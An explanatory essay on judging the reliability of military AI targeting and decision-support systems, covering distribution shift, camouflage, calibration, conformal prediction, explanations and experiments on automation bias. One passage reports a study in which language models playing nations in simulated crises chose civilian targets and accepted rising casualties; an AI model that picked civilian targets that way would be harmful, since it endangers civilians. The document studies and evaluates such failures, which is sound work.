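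The angle alone could well have caused the failure. In a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, a model mislabelled a vehicle in 97% of the poses it could be rotated into. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) tested 38 more recent networks. All of them still did worse on unusual poses, but those trained on very large image collections lost much less accuracy. The 97% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current model. Collecting enough training images is also harder for military targets, because developers can't photograph Russian missile launchers from every side as freely as they can pedestrians.

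### Why the field differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it encounters in use. Weather is the simplest cause. In Ukraine the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, and Manson reports that on a boat with a single camera, one drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. Developers can train a model on snowy images, but Jatho and Kroll note that training on one kind of distortion doesn't improve performance on another, so a model trained on snow may still fail in rain.

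Equipment also changes. The algorithms in Ukraine couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so staffs couldn't use them to assess damage. Damaged tanks like this are rare in peacetime pictures but common after a month of war, partly because of the strikes that the software supports.

Civilians also change what they do, which can make a system's flags less accurate even when the software and the enemy stay the same. The drone system described earlier scanned 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 were military. With a specificity of 95%, about 15% of its flags were correct. If families now fled the fighting in covered trucks and drove in columns, and specificity fell to 85%, the system would still find 90 military vehicles but would wrongly flag 1,485 civilian ones. Fewer than 6% of its flags would then be correct.

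An enemy who adapts is a worse problem than snow, because the enemy looks for the cases in which the system fails. Suppose a model finds 95% of uncovered trucks and 20% of trucks draped in cut branches. If 4% of the trucks in the test have branches on them, the model's measured sensitivity is 92%, which is accurate for that mix of trucks. Once the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every truck, sensitivity falls to 20%. A larger test of the same kind would only have measured the 92% more precisely. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

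Jatho and Kroll regard it as an open question whether combining several sensors helps against deception. A truck under branches still gives off heat, so an enemy has to fool more instruments, but each extra input is also another thing to manipulate. Retraining helps, at least for a time. The Americans sent their software vendors satellite pictures of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and detection scores began to recover. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe staff telephoning Microsoft and Amazon to demand a better algorithm overnight. Every such update makes the last test report less relevant, so somebody has to rerun the old tests to check that the new version can still find what the old one found.

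### Scoring plans that have no answer key

Testers can check whether a plan breaks a rule, even though they can't mark it right or wrong as they can a label on a picture. In an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense (2025) describes, AI software produced 1.25 courses of action a second, while human staff took 5.3 minutes over each, making the software about 400 times as fast. An officer said not all of the software's plans were completely viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. Testers can count such mistakes without agreeing on the best plan, and a plans-per-second figure that includes unusable plans is not useful.

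In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) play nations in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions and lasting several turns. He counted how often the models chose civilian targets or targets with both civilian and military uses, and measured how many simulated civilian deaths they accepted. He didn't score the models against correct decisions.

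All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The mean casualty value of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a single-question test would have missed. If each model played 30 crises and the breach rate is the share with at least one civilian strike, the lowest and highest rates represent 5 and 20 crises, with confidence intervals of about 7% to 34% and 49% to 81%. The difference between the models is too large to be chance, but the rates are imprecise.

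The results are weak evidence about the software that armed forces use now. The models are old, and Drinkall tested them as sold, without military adaptation. He doesn't claim to predict how adapted models would behave. A benchmark that counts only breaches also can't identify a good planner, because a model that recommended doing nothing in every crisis would get a perfect score.

A model's setup can change its score even when the questions have correct answers. Suppose a language model has to answer 100 questions about a file of supply reports. It gets 60 right with software that passes it only the newest pages, and 90 right with software that first searches the whole file for the relevant reports. The lower score is a fair basis for comparing the model with rivals tested in the same simple software, while the higher score is a better guide for a staff that will have the search software.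 A force should therefore test a planning model with the same prompts, data feeds and surrounding software that its staff will use.

### What a useful test report would contain

Suppose a vendor tests a truck-recognition system on 720 military and 720 civilian vehicles. The system classifies 1,348 of them correctly, and the vendor advertises 94% accuracy. A better report would break the results down by condition and give a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

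| Condition | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, open ground | 570 of 600: 95% (93–96%) | 12 of 600: 2% (1–3%) |
| Daylight, near homes | 80 of 100: 80% (71–87%) | 15 of 100: 15% (9–23%) |
| Snow | 9 of 20: 45% (26–66%) | 4 of 20: 20% (8–42%) |
| Night | not tested | not tested |

The 94% mostly reflects results on open ground, where five-sixths of the vehicles were. A commander who expects half the traffic to be near homes can use the separate rates to work out what to expect there. The empty row makes it obvious that there is no figure for night. The report should also give the number of separate scenes behind these counts.

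The report should describe the errors as well as count them. If the 15 false flags near homes were all abandoned army trucks, the system would be wasting munitions, but if three were ambulances, a commander would want to know what those three had in common. Testers should also record which mistakes a reviewer would probably notice, because an officer in a hurry is more likely to catch a bus labelled as a tank than a civilian fuel truck labelled as a military one.

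The rows show where the system's use should be limited. It might be fit to nominate vehicles in open ground by day, but in snow only to suggest where analysts should look. The limits also depend on what a mistake would destroy. Manson told Bateman that planners would accept more errors in a part of the Pacific that civilian ships had had time to leave than in a city. The report should name the software version, the sensor, the range of angles and the date, and say which changes would require a new test. Browne and Bailey would also require evidence that the training data suit the mission, that somebody monitors the system after delivery and that its users know its weaknesses. They want a system to have to meet each requirement separately, so one with excellent accuracy but untrained users would still fail.

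Every figure in the table is an average, but an average over narrower conditions can change the decision. Suppose one vehicle in 20 near a certain town's homes is military, and the system flags a truck there. The pooled results, 92% of military vehicles flagged and 4% of civilian ones, give a probability of about 53% that the truck is military. The results for daylight near homes put it at about 22%. An officer who used the pooled rates would think the flag was probably right, when it is probably wrong. The 22% is uncertain, because it comes from 200 vehicles, and the officer may know something about this truck that no test covered, but it is still a much better starting point than the pooled figure.

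Testing an image-recognition system in every combination of conditions would take a great many labelled pictures. Six kinds of weather, five camera angles, ten types of terrain and 20 types of vehicle make 6,000 combinations, so 100 pictures of each would mean 600,000. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, according to The Wire China. A force can reduce the work by testing the combinations it expects on its next missions and forbidding use of the system in the others until somebody has tested them. Some combinations can't be tested in advance because there are no pictures of them. The Americans got the pictures they needed for Ukraine when the Russian tanks were already lined up on the road to Kyiv.

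## Methods for judging the reliability of a single output

When software flags something in an image taken under conditions it wasn't tested in, an officer still has to decide how much to trust the flag. Developers can attach a score, a warning, a set of possible labels or an explanation to each output, and the officer can look for evidence that the software didn't have. These methods all address the individual output, but the reliability of most of them depends on the past cases used to develop and test them.

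### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score such as the 0.97 on the staff officer's screen is useful only if the system is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if, for every score p,

P(output is correct | score = p) = p

Nobody can check this exactly, because hardly any two outputs have the same score. Testers instead sort the outputs into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

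ECE = sum over all bins of (outputs in the bin ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average score|

The next table shows an invented test with 1,000 outputs, each of which labels a vehicle as military or civilian.

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Share right | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 54% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 62% | 3 | 0.3 |
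| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 70% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 78% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 88% | 9 | 4.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6.8 percentage points. The error is larger in the top bin, where outputs with a score of about 0.97 were right 88% of the time. Officers are most likely to act on outputs from that bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 9 points here.

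The invented system is overconfident in every bin, and Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. A small network with a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A network with 110 layers was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. They suggest, though they don't claim to have proved, that a large network soon classifies almost all its training pictures correctly and can then improve its training score only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

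Developers can correct much of this after training. A network computes a raw number for each label, then turns these numbers into probabilities. In temperature scaling, developers divide all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen using held-back labelled pictures. A constant above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which label comes first. In the invented test, a constant of 1.75 would turn 0.97 into the correct 0.88. It would also turn 0.85 into 0.73, although 78% of those outputs were right, so one constant doesn't fit every bin. The method also assumes that the held-back pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures in use.

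### Calibrated on average, wrong in one place

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles with a score of 0.9, the ECE was zero even though the score was 54 points too high for the vehicles near homes, because smaller errors in the other direction cancelled this error. Even where errors don't cancel, a small group hardly affects the ECE because it is a weighted average, so a group that makes up 1% of the cases and has scores that are off by 50 points adds only half a point. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also computes the ECE within each group and reports the worst one, which would be 54 points in the vehicle example.

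Multicalibration goes further and adjusts the scores until they are calibrated within each of many groups. Somebody usually has to list the groups first, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that the method may overlook groups that nobody chose. *MCGrad* (2025), by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, reports that industry has made little use of such methods, partly because practitioners struggle to specify the groups, and proposes an algorithm that doesn't need a list. For armed forces, the amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), these methods typically need tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples, and no force is likely to have that many labelled pictures of trucks beside apartment blocks.

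Distribution shift can worsen calibration for every group at once. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models trained on photographs had an ECE above 55 points when classifying sketches. A new correction method often reduced this to below 15 points, which is still a large error for anyone who takes a confidence score of 0.97 literally. The Air Force's missile-finding program produced an estimate of its own accuracy that was about 65 points too high.

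*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared many such corrections on eight tasks, including medical scans from unfamiliar machines and wildlife photographs from new places. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten pictures already there, made single models better calibrated on shifted pictures but often worse calibrated on familiar ones. A developer who adjusts a model's confidence scores for snow may therefore make them less reliable in sunshine. Building on a large, broadly trained network instead of training from scratch improved calibration, and so did averaging several models in an ensemble. Combining the two worked best, though adding texture pictures for ensembles often made their calibration worse.

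An officer can use arithmetic to correct for one kind of shift, a change in how common the target is. Suppose that 0.97 was a calibrated score in a test where one building in five was a weapons store, and that only one in 100 is a store in the officer's town, though stores look the same in both places. A score of 0.97 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. The odds before the system processed the picture were 1 to 4, so the picture multiplied them by about 129. In the officer's town, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 129 to 99, which is a probability of about 57%.

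### Letting the software withhold an answer

Abstention means that software answers only if its score exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to people. In the invented test, the system was right in 78% of all cases. With a threshold of 0.8, it would answer 70% of cases and be right in 85% of those. With a threshold of 0.9, it would answer half and be right in 88% of those. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but more work for the analysts, who get mainly the difficult pictures.

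*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this trade-off with the best one possible. A perfect ranking of a system's outputs would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If the system is right in a share *a* of all cases and answers a share *c* of them, its accuracy on the answered cases would then be 100% when *c* is no larger than *a*, and *a* ÷ *c* when *c* is larger. With a perfect ranking, the invented system could answer 78% of cases without a mistake. When it answers 70%, its real accuracy is 85%, which is 15 points below the ideal.

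Part of this gap is unavoidable because some pictures are ambiguous. The rest comes from limits of the model, poor ranking, small test sets, flaws in training and distribution shift. Better calibration does little to close the gap. If developers lower every 0.97 to 0.88 and every 0.85 to 0.78, the scores match the actual accuracy more closely, but their order stays the same, so the software withholds the same answers. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change the order slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, averaging the predictions of five independently trained networks helped most, because it moved doubtful cases down the ranking.

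They also tested the models on data that differed from the training data, using artificially corrupted photographs and cancer slides from a different hospital. As the difference grew, the models fell further below the ideal and became what the paper calls "over-confidently wrong". Abstention can therefore fail when an officer most needs it. Their analysis also counts every error equally, whereas a force would want software to withhold an answer sooner near homes than in open ground. The screen also has to show withheld answers differently from negative ones. Otherwise, an officer may assume an unflagged building is safe to ignore when the software never classified it.

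### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

Software can also check whether a picture resembles anything in its training data. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and similar pictures usually get similar lists. If a new picture's list is far from those of all the training pictures, the software can warn the officer or lower the score. This could help the officer in the earlier example who saw a score of 0.97 over a type of roof the developers had never photographed.

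The results so far are mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues tried adjusting each score according to this distance. The adjustment greatly improved calibration on breast scans from a new type of scanner, made little difference on several other tasks, and sometimes worsened calibration on tissue slides stained by a different procedure. They measured the accuracy of the adjusted scores, which is only indirect evidence of how many unusual images such a method would catch.

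A warning based on a picture's distance from the training data, measured in the network's own features, can only reflect differences the network has learned to represent. If it never learned to represent a red crescent on a roof, an ambulance may lie very close to the military vans in the training data. An inflatable decoy tank should also lie close to real tanks, because it was made to look like one. A real tank under snow may set off a warning even though the software has labelled it correctly. A warning is therefore a good reason to look again, but its absence is weak evidence that the label is right. A change across a whole stream of pictures is easier to detect. If 2% of test pictures set off the warning and 15% of today's 1,000 pictures do, something about the sensor, the weather or the enemy has almost certainly changed.

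### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose testers have 99 labelled pictures that the model didn't train on, and want sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time. For each picture they record an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.75, the software lists every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25 for a new picture. If the model gives 0.70 to "military truck", 0.28 to "civilian truck" and 0.02 to "bus", the set contains both kinds of truck, and the officer can see that the software hasn't ruled out a civilian one.

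The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its own value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%. In general, if α is the error rate that the testers accept,

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a worse model produces larger sets. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means roughly that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Snow or a new enemy tactic violates that condition.

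Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it applies to the average over all cases. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 vehicles a set containing "military", "civilian" or both, and 900 of the sets contain the correct label. If 400 sets contain both labels, these can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 single-label sets. An officer who sees a set containing only "military" might assume a 90% chance that it is right, but single-label sets are right only 83% of the time.

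*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

### Why nobody can guarantee every single case

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can give an officer a useful guarantee for the particular picture on the screen. Suppose a method outputs a set of labels that must include the true one at least 95% of the time for every possible picture, whatever the world is like. Now imagine a world that matches reality except that one picture, and others almost identical to it, show civilian trucks. If this group of pictures is small enough, the labelled examples will almost certainly include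 none of them. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and has to treat the picture in the same way. To meet the requirement in the imagined world, it must include "civilian truck" at least 95% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to every other label. With 20 possible labels, the set would contain at least 19 of them on average, which is useless to the officer. The result doesn't apply to inputs that have a real chance of recurring exactly, but drone pictures practically never do.

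Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. They proved that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better than the crude solution of raising the overall guarantee from 95% to 99.5%. Then, even if all the errors fell on a group making up a tenth of cases, its error rate would be only 5%. For groups as small as 1% of cases, the overall guarantee would have to be 99.95%. Prediction intervals that contain the true value that often are usually too wide to be useful.

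Testers can obtain guarantees for groups chosen in advance by running the conformal procedure separately on each group's labelled cases. Vovk shows that they can also group cases by true label. They could then guarantee, for instance, that the set omits "civilian" for at most 1% of civilian vehicles, which is close to what a commander needs to protect civilians. With fewer than 99 labelled civilian vehicles from the relevant group, the set would always have to include "civilian" to meet that guarantee, and the earlier test report had only 20 in snow.

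Barber and colleagues also allow the groups to overlap, and apply the most cautious cut-off of any group the case belongs to. An officer looking at a daylight picture of a truck near homes would no longer have to choose between the groups "daylight pictures" and "trucks near homes", as long as both were on the list and common enough. But if the list of groups is too rich for the amount of data, the guarantees become as useless as before.

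Nobody can therefore prove, without assumptions, that a system is right about one particular building, and a vendor who claims to have such a proof is wrong. Replacing the software with a human analyst wouldn't help, because the theorem covers every way of learning from past examples alone. It does not rule out using sensible assumptions, such as that two trucks of the same model look alike from the same angle, or new facts about the building. It would be reasonable to ask the force to state which group its error rate comes from, why this building belongs to that group, and what else it has checked.

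### Explanations

Explainable AI is research on making AI outputs understandable to people. For image classifiers, the explanation is often a heatmap highlighting the parts of the picture that most affected the result. If a system flagged a truck because of the dirt road beneath it, a heatmap might highlight the road, and an officer could reject the flag. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both include explainability among the factors that matter for responsible military AI, and much of the early research came from projects run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

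In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help engineers find faults and are much less useful to the people who use a system in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use. A supervisor could read the explanations, but in combat there is no time for a full one, and a short one may leave out the factor that matters.

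A bad explanation can also be convincing. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which one heatmap shows a model's evidence that a dog in a picture is a Siberian husky and another shows its evidence that the same dog is a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look remarkably similar. A supervisor who saw only the first would probably find it reassuring, even though it would have looked much the same for an absurd label.

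Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a box to tick and put people in charge of systems they hardly know. He would prefer handlers to train with one system for a long time and get to know it as owners know their dogs.

The argument is strongest for fast combat, which is what Wood mostly has in mind. A reviewer who has half an hour to examine a warehouse has time to study a heatmap and compare it with the picture. A handler's familiarity also depends on the system staying the same, and Maven's developers sometimes replaced an algorithm overnight. But Wood is right that predicting when a system will fail is more useful to an officer than a plausible explanation of a particular output.

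The explanations may also be inaccurate. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, reports on a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about popular methods that assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Different methods give very different explanations of the same prediction, and one method may give different explanations after a small change to the model. A vendor defending a contract could choose the explanation that looks best. Von Luxburg also presented a theoretical result that such explanations are faithful if they include every combination of features that interact in the model. That is practical for simple models, which need little explanation. A model with only 20 features has over a million possible combinations, and an image classifier has far more features.

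Explanations may still expose some errors. If a heatmap highlights a note in the margin of a scan or the road under a truck, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the label. A heatmap that highlights the truck is much weaker evidence that the label is right, as the husky and flute examples show. Engineers can test a heatmap by blanking out the highlighted area. If the score hardly changes, the heatmap was wrong about which part of the image mattered to the score. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations lead soldiers to better decisions.

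### Checks outside the model

The methods so far all use the same picture and the same model. Evidence from another source can change the probability much more. In the earlier drone example, the odds that a flagged vehicle was military were 18 to 99, or about 15%. Suppose a listening post reports a military radio signal from one of the flagged vehicles. If the post reports such signals for 60% of military vehicles and 3% of civilian ones, the report is 20 times as likely if the vehicle is military. Multiplying the earlier odds by this likelihood ratio gives 360 to 99, or a probability of about 78%. By the earlier formula, a strike would then have the lower expected harm only if hitting civilians by mistake were less than about 3.6 times as bad as missing a target.

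It is also evidence when the listening post picks up nothing. The post picks up nothing from 40% of military vehicles and 97% of civilian ones, so if it was listening and picked up nothing, the probability that the flagged vehicle is military falls from 15% to about 7%. An officer who asks for confirmation and ignores the lack of it will overestimate how many flags are right.

This calculation is valid only if the listening post and the drone software make mistakes independently. Civilian vehicles that the software wrongly flags must be no more likely than other civilian vehicles to produce a false radio report. That may not be true of ambulances, which are large, travel in groups and carry radios.

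Suppose an intelligence summary also describes the vehicle as military. If the summary were an independent source with the same likelihood ratio of 20, the probability would rise to 98.6%. But if its author copied the description from the database that stores the listening post's reports, the summary would say "military" whether or not the report was true, and the probability would stay at 78%. Even if authors copy the database only nine times in ten and otherwise investigate for themselves as reliably as the listening post, the summary has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raises the probability to 79%. An officer who treated it as independent would expect to be wrong in about one in 70 such cases but would be wrong in more than one in five.

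Someone has to trace each report back to the observation behind it, rather than just count the reports. Drone and satellite pictures aren't fully independent sources if the same model classified both, because the same learned shortcut could have misled it twice. An analyst who sees the model's box around the vehicle before judging the picture isn't fully independent either. A force can easily get more independent judgments by showing some analysts the picture without the box and asking what they see.

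Contrary information is useful only if it reaches the person who decides. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and to poor cooperation, both between the crew and the system and between units. He thinks better communication would have prevented the shootdown, but an explanation of how the system worked would not have.

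The officer also needs to know how old the information is. Suppose that 5% of the buildings in a military database change their use every year. A record that was initially correct has a 95% chance of still being correct after one year, but only about a 60% chance after ten. Copying it into a new target list can give it a new date even though nobody has looked at the building again, so the list should show the date of the last observation. An outdated record reportedly played a part in the strike on the Iranian school in Minab. Even a highly accurate image classifier can't correct such a record unless somebody runs it on a recent picture of the building and compares the result with the record.

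## Experiments on how people use AI advice and accuracy figures

New information about a building can prevent a wrongful strike only if the officer lets it outweigh the software's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, could interfere with this. So could the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Legal and ethical writers on military AI mostly worry about automation bias, but recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found less of it than those writers would expect.

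### The Israeli experiments

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who assessed intelligence about possible targets in simulated scenarios. They presented the intelligence to some participants as coming from AI and to others as coming from human analysts. The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, described two possible outcomes. Soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer people because they worry about AI's limits and about who answers for its mistakes.

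Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when they expected a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He also reports that more detailed information eliminated the difference between the two groups. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes the slightly weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion to AI.

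This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine proposes, but it doesn't show that they would catch the machine's mistakes. A reviewer who approves fewer recommendations may be rejecting right and wrong ones at the same rate, as if at random. That would prevent some wrongful strikes but leave the same share of approved strikes wrong.

"Aversion" may also be too harsh a word. Preferring the analyst is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable in such cases, and a soldier may have good reason to think it does worse near homes. Soldiers who expect a strike to kill civilians may also want another person to share the responsibility. Approval rates don't distinguish this wish from doubts about accuracy.

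The effect of explanations can also be read in two ways. According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, the scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. Participants may have stopped caring who made the recommendation because they could judge the evidence themselves, which is what a commander would want. Or they may have found the AI's recommendation more convincing just because it came with details, which could make a wrong recommendation more convincing too. Researchers could test this by including recommendations that the source data contradict and counting how many participants reject them.

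The same reader lists vengefulness towards the enemy, being male and being politically conservative among the traits associated with higher approval. If this is right, whether a flag leads to a strike depends partly on who is on duty.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

When a task has right answers, researchers can count the errors that reviewers catch. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave such a task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right. Then they saw ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features obscured.

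After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers gave no accuracy figure. They told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that the testing and training were still going on. Under both descriptions, the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong.

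Horowitz and Kahn had already run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 participants in that study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

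| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed a right answer to a wrong one, when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

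The fourth row comes from a statistical model of the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves. The paper's headline rates for automation bias, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right. The paper also lists overall answer-change rates of 14% and 23%, about twice the rates it discusses, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels.

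Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But a reviewer can also miss an AI error by making the same mistake independently. Suppose both groups identified aircraft as accurately in the easier pictures as they had in practice. Of 100 wrong AI recommendations, cadets would start with the right answer in 77 cases and abandon it in about 8, so they would catch about 69 errors. The young public would start with the right answer in 52 cases and abandon it in about 18, so they would catch about 34. Both groups probably caught fewer than this, because the practice pictures were unobscured and had no time limit. On this estimate, cadets would miss 31 errors, 23 because they misidentified the aircraft themselves and only 8 because they deferred to the AI. Teaching reviewers to recognise aircraft may therefore help them catch more errors than warning them about automation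 bias would.

Kahn and colleagues also report similar rates of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. There is reason to doubt this, because the cadets' rate seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. The rate is based on 516 trials, which is nearly all of the easier trials with AI advice. There should have been about 524 of these, given 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice on four pictures in nine.

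If half of the 516 recommendations were right, and cadets had already answered 77% of those pictures correctly, then about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections came from cadets whose first answers were already right. The other 30 or so came from the roughly 59 cases where the AI could have corrected a mistake. That would still be a high rate of rejecting good advice, but it depends heavily on the assumed 77%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

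It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions in war, but they also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. The model doesn't adjust for the year of the survey, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

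### How a claim about the whole system affects one decision

The two descriptions of the adviser resemble the assurances that officers hear about real systems. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Young members of the public reacted about equally to both descriptions, but in the full sample of 9,000, people were more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested. A general statement about a system can therefore change what people do with a single output.

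Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had heard, but the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the description carried no information. An officer might react the same way to a vendor's empty claim.

A true accuracy figure should affect how people respond to a disagreement. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a person is right with probability *h*, the system is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is

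a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

For a cadet who is right 77% of the time, a system with 90% accuracy is right in 73% of disagreements, so the cadet should usually defer to it. A system with 60% accuracy is right in 31% of disagreements, and the coin-flip advice in the experiment was right in only 23%. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have done better than one who followed them all, but no cadet could have known that. It is hard to judge whether someone's trust or distrust of a system is irrational without knowing what they had reason to believe about it.

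The cadet's 77% is also an average. A cadet who clearly saw all three features of the aircraft may be 98% sure, and should then keep the answer if the system disagrees, because a system with 90% accuracy is right in only about 16% of such disagreements. A cadet who heard the same accuracy figure but saw almost nothing and guessed should change the answer, because the system is 90% likely to be right.

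*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes experiments in which lay people made predictions with the help of a model. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what people had observed. People can learn from experience that a claim is inflated only if they find out which outputs were right. A targeting cell often doesn't find out, so an advertised figure may influence its decisions for much longer than it would in a laboratory.

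A good record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This supports the argument that people stop paying attention to a reliable system, but it doesn't show that attention falls enough to outweigh the benefit of better accuracy. Part of the effect may also come from users of the variable software noticing the changes in accuracy and becoming more alert.

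### A checklist that increased trust

A developer can give users a fuller account of a system than a single figure. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for designing and assessing AI systems, based on the standards that American intelligence agencies apply to written analysis. Assessors score a system from 1 to 4 on each of nine criteria: sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing (separating the underlying information from assumptions and judgements), analysis of alternatives, customer relevance, logical argumentation, consistency, accuracy and visualization. A system with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks on the other eight criteria would score 33 out of 36.

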